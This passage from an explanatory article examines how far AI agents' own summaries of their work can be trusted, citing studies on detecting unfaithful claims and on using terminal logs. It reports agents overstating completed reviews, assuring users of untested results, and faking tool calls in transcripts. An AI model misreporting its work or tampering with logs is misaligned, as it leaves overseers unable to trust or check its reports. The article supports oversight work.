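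Using a separate model removes the agent's control over what the reader sees, but the second model also makes mistakes. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60 per cent of them. FaithDetector, which gives the same model specific instructions based on common errors, caught 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. Those figures cover only claims that the researchers had identified and could settle. Checking claims also can't reveal the Django risk, because there was no claim about it.

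Writing a new summary from the full record might help. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, rewriting reports this way at about the same length raised correct answers from 67 to 75 per cent. Instructions to target particular kinds of information produced no detectable further gain. The experiment supports going back to the record, but it doesn't show that the writer has to be a different model.

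The terminal record did much better than the reports in the same study, but it was nearly four times as long, and a person might not read all of it as the model did. A short count from the log, such as "31 of 40 files opened", would be easier to read and would contradict a false claim of a complete review. None of these studies tested such a count with people. It could also mislead, since in the study by Smyth and colleagues, 18 per cent of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

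The log also has to be kept where the agent can't tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The case for agent-written summaries

A developer with several agents may not have time to read even one trace, so short reports are useful. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the reports had roughly a quarter of the text of the terminal record and supported about 70 per cent as many correct answers. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly, so much of the information missing from the reports was available to them, but it is difficult for users to know what to ask.

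An agent can solve that problem by reporting what it did not check. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next attempt. They suggest that the agent should have reported that the test succeeded with a stand-in and that nobody had yet tried the real program. This would make the report only a sentence longer, though they have not tested whether it changes what readers do.

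The fire-drill agent could have written: "I emailed all 200 staff about the first drill in the calendar, which is for the North building. I did not look for other drills." The manager would then know to check for other drills, and could confirm the report in seconds if it linked to the search.
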